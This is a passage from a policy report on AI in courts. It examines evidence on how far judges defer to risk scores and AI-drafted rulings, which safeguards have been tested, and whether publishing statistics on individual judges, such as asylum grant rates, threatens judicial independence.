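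Appeals and reversals can show whether faster decisions are worse, but only if the losing side can appeal. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, so few are likely to challenge a wrong judgment. An evaluator there would have to reread a sample of files, as Worledge and colleagues did.

*IA en el sistema judicial* (2026), from the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC, recommends limited pilots that courts can evaluate. Comparing early and late adopters, as suggested for Shenzhen's system, would provide stronger evidence if a lottery decided which courts went first. Assigning whole courts would avoid the main weakness of the Pakistani trial. The pilot would need to run for several years, because people may file more claims once they learn a court decides faster.

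## Do judges defer to machine recommendations?

Judges sometimes defer to machine recommendations. The best evidence comes from American field studies of risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. In these studies, judges followed some advice they would otherwise have rejected but overrode a great deal of it. Almost no studies have tested how judges treat rulings drafted by a language model.

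Most of the rules in the previous sections rely on a judge to make the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, for example, and India's draft regulations would allow AI advice on sentencing if a judge evaluates the matter independently. This safeguard can fail because a judge may accept bad advice or reject good advice.

### Why judges follow advice, and why they ignore it

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* describes experiments in which experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after receiving a sentencing demand. Their sentences moved towards the demand even when they knew it was random or had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

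In a further experiment, a high demand brought incriminating arguments to mind more easily, which may explain its influence. In the hotel dispute, a judge who sees the software's figure of €60,000 may therefore think first of reasons to cut the price and sincerely believe that those reasons led to the figure.

Time pressure gives judges a reason to save effort. *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024) reports that American pretrial hearings often last less than five minutes, and that some judges told the researcher Esthappan they used risk scores for efficiency.

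Judges also fear blame, so following a recommendation is safer for them than overriding it, as with predicted sentences in China. The judges Esthappan studied thought carefully about how a decision would reflect on them. They often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to result from poverty or addiction, because a mistake in such a case posed little risk to their reputation.

Overriding a machine's recommendation can be as harmful as deferring to it. Research on American bail decisions found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. Encouraging every judge to override more often could therefore make decisions worse.

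### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest field evidence comes from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which studied first hearings after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, the judge either releases the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

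Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the case numbers because only one clerk knew which came next. The analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 cases in each group, which was about 75% of the cases without scores and 74% of those with them.

These nearly identical totals hide some deference. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. Their counts show that the judge moved in both directions:

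| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The judge became slightly more lenient when the tool recommended leniency and stricter when it recommended cash bail, and the two changes cancelled out. But the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

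Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool more often did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions. Nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released, but random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate the difference in error rates. Following every recommendation would have produced more errors, especially by imposing cash bail on people who would not have offended, so the judge's freedom to override the tool was a useful safeguard in this court.

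An important limit of the trial is that its data come from only one judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations to explore how the estimated effect could differ if several judges with different habits had heard the cases. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, with data on all the information available to the judges.

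### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Kentucky

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies, and recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. An earlier version of the paper found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

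Judges departed from some recommendations because they had goals other than reducing risk. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but judges were lenient towards young defendants because courts have long treated the young as less to blame. The score measures only risk, so a judge can reasonably reject a recommendation even when the prediction behind it is correct.

Another study of Virginia covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. The recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding jail by 6% to 16%, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Overall incarceration need not have fallen, because judges may also have become harsher towards people with high scores.

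Kentucky offers a way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The state had used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In June 2011 it began recommending that judges not demand money bail from lower-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright compared cases above and below the cut-off for this recommendation, before and after it began.

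Judges already had the scores, so the advice told them nothing new about a defendant's risk, yet it increased the use of bail without money by 50%. Albright argues that it should have changed nothing if judges used algorithms only to improve their predictions, and concludes that it gave them "cover": judges who followed it would suffer less for their mistakes. A recommendation might also influence judges by showing them what lawmakers consider normal, which is hard to distinguish from protection against blame. Judges rejected lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

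Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of Kentucky defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by only four. The review *Man and machine* (2026) similarly concludes that, overall, AI aids have had a "modest or inexistent" effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### From risk scores to drafted rulings

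These findings probably apply best to outcome prediction. A predicted sentence or award is also a short piece of advice that a judge can weigh against other information, and it can anchor the judge or shield them from blame. The Kentucky results suggest that judges would defer more where a superior is alerted when a judge deviates from the prediction, as can happen in China.

Judges may defer more to a drafted ruling than to a risk score. Rejecting a score takes little effort, because the judge has to make an order either way, but rejecting a draft means writing a new one. A draft also includes arguments for its result, which a numerical score does not.

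The judge may also have less independent information. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family. A judge who relies on an AI summary may know the facts only through the software that also proposes the ruling.

Judges also get less feedback on drafting tools than on risk scores. A bail judge may learn that a released defendant failed to return, but a judge who signs a flawed draft may never find out about the flaw unless someone appeals. For all these reasons, the modest effects of risk scores give little reason to expect that drafting tools will have modest effects too. No study has directly compared how much judges defer to the two kinds of tool.

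### Experiments with language models

The debt-case experiment by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to counting how many of an AI's errors people catch and how many they adopt. Law students who saw the AI's recommendations answered about 94% of the legal questions correctly, compared with 93% for the AI alone.

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but adopted some, including on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. The benefit of following good advice outweighed this harm. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed. Unaided students caught this in 11 of them, and assisted students in 17. In 11 reviews, more serious defects should have blocked the judgment entirely. Unaided students caught eight of these, and assisted students caught nine.

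The questions, such as whether a document supports the date of the last payment, had checkable answers. Errors in a draft may be harder to catch when the question is how to weigh conflicting testimony.

In the Pakistani trial, working judges used about a fifth of their prompts to ask the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write a ruling without much input from them, according to Mehmood and colleagues. They used nearly 60% only to seek information, and in the rest they seemed to have already reached a legal conclusion.

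The researchers also used a language model to compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training. The later opinions were rated better in 59% of comparisons for judges who had the chatbot and training designed for it, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers' combined ratings matched the model's about 71% of the time. These results suggest that the first group's writing did not get worse, but the researchers did not count the false facts or precedents that judges adopted from the chatbot. Data on reversals by higher courts may take years to arrive.

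Some deference could improve rulings. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with an experiment that other researchers had run on professional judges. The model applied the law correctly in every test case, while the judges did so in 52%. But the model and the judges worked separately, so the comparison does not show whether a judge using the model would recognise its mistakes in a real file with disputed facts.

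No published experiment seems to have measured how often working judges sign AI-drafted rulings that contain planted errors. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether human review works for drafting tools.

### Which safeguards have been tested

Requiring written reasons could make judges think harder, but the effect depends on which judges must give them. If only judges who depart from the machine's recommendation must explain themselves, following it becomes the easier choice. Requiring reasons either way would be more balanced, as long as judges don't ask the software to write them. But the anchoring experiments suggest that a judge can give honest reasons for a figure that the machine's recommendation influenced.

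No experiment seems to have tested how such a duty affects judges who use AI. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tested a related duty to reason from established legal doctrine, but on language models acting as law clerks, not on judges.

Some experimental evidence supports having judges reach a decision before they see a machine's recommendation. In simulated criminal cases, incorrect advice from a supposed AI system made people less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgment. The experiments did not test this approach in working courts.

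The judge in the hotel dispute could record a provisional award before opening the software's proposal. The court would then also know how often the proposal changed the judge's mind. But this would use up much of the time a drafting tool saves, and it cannot work if the judge needs the software's summary to form a first view. A court could save some of that time by requiring a provisional decision only on a single figure, such as damages, or only in a random sample of cases.

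Researchers have mostly studied disclosure to the parties as a question of public trust. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 participants rated decisions by AI alone as less fair than human decisions, but viewed joint human and AI decisions much like human ones.

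The second result weakens the worry that telling people about AI assistance will make them distrust a ruling. But the participants rated fairness and did not look for errors, so neither experiment shows that disclosure helps parties find mistakes. Disclosure may reassure parties even when the judge barely checked the output. A notice would also help little in the Los Angeles debt cases, where few defendants respond.

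Training has the best field evidence, though most of it concerns how judges use a tool. The Pakistani judges attended six 90-minute lectures on using the chatbot and checking its answers. The lectures moved them towards tasks whose results are easier to check, but also made them use the chatbot far more, so they may have handed over more decisions in total, even if these were a smaller share of their requests.

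Understanding a tool does not necessarily change a judge's decisions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) tested explanations that showed judges how different facts would have changed a defendant's risk score. After extra training, all four judges in the second round could summarise what the explanations meant, but they decided cases as before. Some judges also said they often deferred to the scores. The researchers found that an account of the original training did not match the instructions judges had received.

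Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires that judges who use risk scores be warned about the scores' limits. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. Plainer language and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference. The participants were not judges, but the result suggests that rules relying on users' awareness of automation bias may not work well.

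People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being warned that it can. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI answers, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The survey cannot prove that seeing invented citations made students careful, because careful students may find more of them. Courts could test this by including known errors in training files.

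**Monitoring how often judges depart from the machine** can be misleading, because the rate doesn't show whether they were right to depart. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and two judges each override it 50 times, a departure rate of 5%. The first judge corrects all 50 errors, while the second corrects only five and replaces 45 good recommendations with bad ones.

Judges can agree with most of a tool's recommendations without deferring to it. The Dane County judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations when the judge had not seen them and about 75% when the judge had, and only that increase showed the tool's influence. To measure deference, a court therefore needs a comparison group, which it can create by withholding the tool's output in a random share of cases. To find out whether deference is harmful, it also needs someone to check a sample of the decisions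 independently.

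## Does measuring individual judges threaten their independence?

Figures about individual judges threaten judicial independence mainly when they reach someone who can promote, discipline or remove the judge. There is little direct evidence that publishing the figures distorts rulings. Without such figures, though, nobody could have shown how much the outcome of an asylum claim depends on who decides it.

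### The case for measuring judges

Supporters of measurement appeal to accountability, which the University of Chicago defines as the notion that public officials should answer to someone for their decisions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judges exercise public power, so the public should be able to check how they use it.
2. Courts should treat like cases alike.
3. Some judges differ by more than their cases can explain, and only figures for individual judges reveal this, because an appeal examines one ruling at a time.
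4. Outsiders should therefore be allowed to measure individual judges.

The best evidence of unexplained differences between judges comes from asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. Its most careful comparison was between judges on the same court deciding claims from the same country, excluding judges with fewer than 50 such claims. The courts assigned nearly all cases at random.

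| Court and applicants | Strictest judge granted | Most lenient judge granted | Court average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The two Los Angeles judges, for example, each decided more than 115 Chinese claims. If the two Miami judges received the same mix of claims, at least 83 of every 100 claims would have ended differently before the other judge.

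Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not measure the strength of each claim, but with random assignment, the average strength should be similar across judges over many cases. Random assignment also weakens a common objection to using success rates. *Is There a Selection Effect in Administrative Law?* (Schafer, 2020) describes a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who concluded that we can infer nothing about the law from success rates at trial because the parties choose which disputes to fight. Asylum seekers file before they know their judge, so their choice to file affects every judge on a court in much the same way.

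Rehaag's Canadian studies cover a later step, when the Federal Court decides whether to grant permission, called leave, to challenge a refused refugee claim. The applicant only has to show a fairly arguable case, yet judges' grant rates ranged from 1% to 77%. Rehaag (2012), in *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations*, found that the average rate was 16.38% and that more than 36% of judges granted leave at least 50% more or less often than average. Rehaag considered whether the appointing party, or a Supreme Court ruling that changed the standard of review, could explain the gaps. According to MIR Online's *The Asylum Crapshoot*, location and period did not explain most of them either.

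Mactavish (2015), a judge of that court, answered the criticism in a speech, *The Role of the Federal Court in the Canadian Refugee Determination Process*. Mactavish accepted that some judges grant leave more often than others and said the court was working on a more consistent approach, but added that judges "are, and should be, independent" and that perfect consistency would never happen. Mactavish also said that a judge on immigration duty decides 20 leave applications a day, four days a week, alongside urgent requests to stop deportations.

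This is a good reason not to expect identical rates, but it doesn't explain differences as large as the ones Rehaag found. Independence means that nobody may order a judge to grant more applications, but it doesn't require keeping the number the judge grants from the public.

### The case against

Opponents start from judicial independence:

1. Judges must decide free from pressure, including indirect pressure, "from any quarter or for any reason", in the words of the UN principles that Satterthwaite quotes.
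2. Published figures put pressure on judges, because they mislead readers, invite attacks on named people and expose anyone far from the average.
3. Judges under pressure rule differently.
4. The law should therefore restrict the measurement of individual judges.

The conclusion also requires that no milder remedy would work.

A Canadian case from 2012 shows how an accurate figure can mislead. A couple sought protection from the woman's violent former boyfriend. The Immigration and Refugee Board member who rejected their claim had accepted only 1.9% of 108 claims the year before. The couple argued that this rate alone would make a reasonable person suspect bias.

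The Federal Court disagreed, as Administrative Law Matters' *Statistical Evidence and Bias* (2012) recounts. Justice Zinn said an informed person would first ask whether the board assigned cases at random, whether the country averages were accurate, and whether courts overturned this member's decisions unusually often. The member had also found that the couple could live safely in Budapest, 200 kilometres from their home town. Any other member would very likely have refused them too, so even a proven bias might not have affected their case.

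The ruling also supports the argument against a ban, because answering Zinn's questions would take more data about individual decision-makers. If the law prohibited the expert analysis Zinn wanted, a claimant who did face a biased judge could not produce it.

There is less evidence that statistics lead to attacks on judges. France's official review found only one confirmed case of intimidation that came directly from open data. Satterthwaite describes a more serious danger, which is that autocratic leaders, organised criminals or powerful companies that already target judges could use AI for surveillance and manipulation. But they can analyse rulings privately, so a ban on publishing the results would do little to stop them.

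The concern about averages is stronger, because an average does not measure correctness. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the one deciding fairly. Pressure to conform could also make judges' grant rates more similar without making the judges treat like cases alike. Suppose two judges consider the same 100 claims. One grants only the 30 claims based on political persecution, and the other grants only the 30 based on domestic violence. Their grant rates are identical, but 60 of the 100 outcomes depend on which judge decides the claim.

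Law professor Stephen Legomsky replied to *Refugee Roulette* by cautioning against drastic responses to unequal outcomes, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues propose nothing drastic in *Refugee Roulette*. They reject quotas and recommend better training and more effective appeals.

### Do judges rule differently when people are watching?

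Research on elected judges is the usual evidence that outside pressure changes rulings. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, note that trial judges in 39 American states periodically stand for re-election. Voters know little about judges' work, so a single publicised case can decide their opinion of a judge, and they are more likely to notice a sentence that seems too light than one that seems too harsh. Huber and Gordon therefore predicted that judges would become harsher as an election approached.

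They found this pattern in 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s. They estimated that elections accounted for 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment, or about 30 to 45 days per case, according to Knowt's study notes, *Accountability and Coercion*. Pennsylvania's sitting judges face no opponent, since voters only choose whether to keep them.

Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012) found a similar cycle in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning, largely because judges more often exceeded the sentencing guideline range. The risk to judges' careers appears real. *Electoral Connection in Court* reports that judges whose districts became more conservative did not change their sentencing and were re-elected less often.

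Elections are an imperfect comparison with judge analytics. Voters can end a judge's career, which a website usually can't do. Voters also push judges towards harsher sentences, whereas a published ranking would push both harsh and lenient judges towards the middle. In Huber and Gordon's theory, the distortion comes partly from voters knowing too little, so reliable figures on hundreds of sentences might protect a judge from a campaign built on one notorious case. But an opponent could also use those figures to attack a judge who is lenient on average.

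The election studies therefore show that judges respond to threats to their jobs, but they don't show whether judges respond to statistics. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers showed randomly chosen judges their own statistics, or published them, and then compared those judges' rulings with the rulings of other judges. The closest evidence is what happened after researchers published statistics on asylum judges.

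In July 2006, TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reported wide gaps between US immigration judges. The attorney general ordered a review the following month. The agency that runs the immigration courts confirmed the problem, attributed it to a relatively small number of judges, and introduced more training, mentoring and supervision.

The gaps then narrowed, according to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, but widened again by an average of 27% between the 2008–2010 and 2011–2016 fiscal years. They grew in 12 of the 16 courts it compared. In Newark, the strictest judge denied 98.6% of claims and the most lenient denied 15.7%. TRAC suggests that pressure to decide cases faster may have contributed. Its measure uses only the highest and lowest denial rates on each court, so a single outlier can change the gap, and the longer second period gave more judges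 a chance to record an extreme rate.

Success rates in refugee cases varied less between Canadian judges after Rehaag's first study. Meurrens Law's *Judicial Review Success Rates on Refugee Matters based on the Judge* reports the share of all applications that eventually succeeded, by judge. The rates ranged from 0.7% to 33.8% in 2008–2011 and from 1.8% to 22.8% in 2013–2016. The most lenient judge's rate was about 48 times the strictest judge's in the first period and about 13 times in the second.

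This could be the drift towards the average that opponents fear. It could also reflect the court's own efforts, new judges, or a reform that gave many refugee claimants an appeal before they reached the court. In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations (II)*, Rehaag (2019) examined more than 33,000 cases and judged the court's response insufficient. York University's *Osgoode prof finds refugee determinations in Canada woefully subjective* quotes Rehaag as saying that the problem went beyond a handful of outliers.

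In both countries, publication prompted officials to act, but large gaps remained. The before-and-after figures don't show whether the decisions became more accurate, which matters more than whether the rates became more alike.

### Who is measuring, and what they can do to the judge

The same figure can be harmless in a journal article and threatening in a personnel file.

| Who measures | Power over the judge's career | Main danger |
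|---|---|---|
| Researchers and journalists | None directly, but they can influence voters where judges stand for election | Misleading rankings and personal attacks |
| Parties and their lawyers | Usually none, but they can choose another court or ask for another judge | Forum shopping and unequal access to data |
| Court presidents and judicial councils | Often appraisals, assignments and promotions | Conformity with superiors' wishes |
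| Governments | Varies, but can include appointments and dismissals | Reprisals for rulings against the state |

American immigration judges are in a weak position because their courts are part of the Justice Department. When the attorney general ordered a review of TRAC's findings, he was examining the records of judges in his own department. The agency that runs the immigration courts promised that its new supervision would not improperly interfere with judges' decisions. Canada's Federal Court judges, by contrast, have secure tenure, so a minister cannot simply dismiss one whose grant rate he or she dislikes.

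Satterthwaite warns that court software can impose speed targets and that judges may face reprisals for departing from a machine's recommendation. China's deviation alerts, which can reach a judge's superiors, show how such reprisals could happen.

Satterthwaite notes that a biased case-assignment algorithm could send cases against the government to pro-government judges. Detailed records of how judges rule would make such an algorithm easier to build. Public records would also help outsiders detect the bias, as long as they could see both the judges' names and how the cases were assigned. A Polish court has asked the CJEU about the country's judge-assignment system, whose source code is not public. In a single draw, the system gave one judge 56 cases and other judges few or none.

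Satterthwaite's main remedy is to let judges decide which AI tools courts adopt. She writes that AI under their control could check sentencing patterns for racial disparities. Judicial control would protect judges from ministers, but not from a court president who is also a judge. It would also let a court avoid measuring itself. In Canada, the Federal Court adopted its measures after an outsider published the figures.

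Restrictions on outsiders can fail to cover the people with the most power over judges. A ban on reusing judges' names from published rulings, like the French one, may still let superiors compare judges using the court's internal records.

### Markou's objection to prediction itself

Christopher Markou, a law scholar at the University of Nottingham, makes an objection that would apply even if the predictions were accurate and unbiased. Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026) presents Markou's argument that law depends on people acting first and a court later judging what they did and giving public reasons. Markou finds this order in the work of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin.

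Courts normally judge people after they act, but forecasts take effect before any judgment once people use them to decide which cases to bring and what to settle for. Managing expectations then replaces giving reasons. Markou concludes that this erodes the freedom to act first and be judged later, and that the problem is more fundamental than how to regulate prediction.

The joiner and the hotel might settle for €50,000 because both trust the 65% forecast. No judge would then explain who was responsible for the warped doors, and the next joiner would have no ruling to learn from.

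The best reply is that prediction has always been part of law, as Holmes recognised. Fuller himself argued that people must be able to know the rules before they act, and lawyers' guesses shaped settlements long before software did. A forecast also binds no one. The hotel can reject it and ask for a judgment, and the judge can depart from it and explain why.

This reply is less convincing when a party can't afford to refuse a settlement, or when the court's own software shows the judge the forecast, which can then influence the decision that is supposed to test it. Markou's argument is therefore strongest against courts' own use of prediction. It gives little support to a ban on naming judges, because a forecast based only on the facts of a case changes the order of events in the same way.

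### Alternatives to a ban

Several milder rules could reduce the harms of measurement while keeping some of its benefits.

Confidential feedback would show judges their own figures beside those of anonymous colleagues. CEPEJ's charter accepts this if only the judge sees the feedback. Judges could correct a pattern in their decisions without public embarrassment, but the public would not learn of the pattern and the court might not act on it.

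**Accredited research access** would let approved researchers study named judges on conditions such as replacing the names with codes before publication. This would prevent commercial rankings but allow work like Rehaag's *Luck of the Draw III* (2024). Rehaag used OpenAI's GPT-3 to extract the results of thousands of requests to postpone deportation, and shared the code and data with other non-commercial researchers. The main risk is that whoever grants access may refuse critics. An independent body could decide who gets access and publish its reasons for each refusal. Journalists would also need a way to qualify.

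Minimum sample sizes are already common in good research. TRAC compares only judges with at least 100 asylum decisions. A hundred decisions are enough to distinguish a judge who grants 5% of claims from one who grants 88%, but not to rank judges near the middle. If a judge has granted 30 of 100 claims, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. A minimum also leaves out new judges and those on small courts.

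Publishers could show that uncertainty more safely by replacing exact ranks with three groups: clearly above the court's average, clearly below it, and not clearly different from it. They could instead keep the ranks and add error margins, but many readers would probably ignore the margins and look only at the order of the names.

None of these rules ensures that the judges being compared heard similar cases. In TRAC's figures, judges at the Krome detention centre in Miami denied between 90.5% and 97.8% of asylum claims, while judges on the city's main immigration court denied between 50.9% and 84.4%. A single ranking would make every Krome judge look harsher than every judge on the main court, even though Krome judges mostly hear claims from detained people. TRAC cautions that cases differ greatly between courts and considers comparisons within one court fairer.

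A **right of reply** would let judges point out such problems before publication. Judges usually can't discuss individual rulings in public, so a court official might have to reply on their behalf. The official should be able to correct errors but not block the figures. A reply might come too late to help a judge whose name had already spread online.

Lawmakers could also restrict how people with power over judges use the figures. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say that nobody should discipline a judge solely for an unusual grant rate, but that such a rate can justify a closer look at the judge's work. A law could apply the same principle to appraisals and promotions, and require anyone who criticises a judge's record to identify specific legal errors. Such a law would be hard to enforce, because a superior who has seen the figures can always give another reason for denying a promotion.
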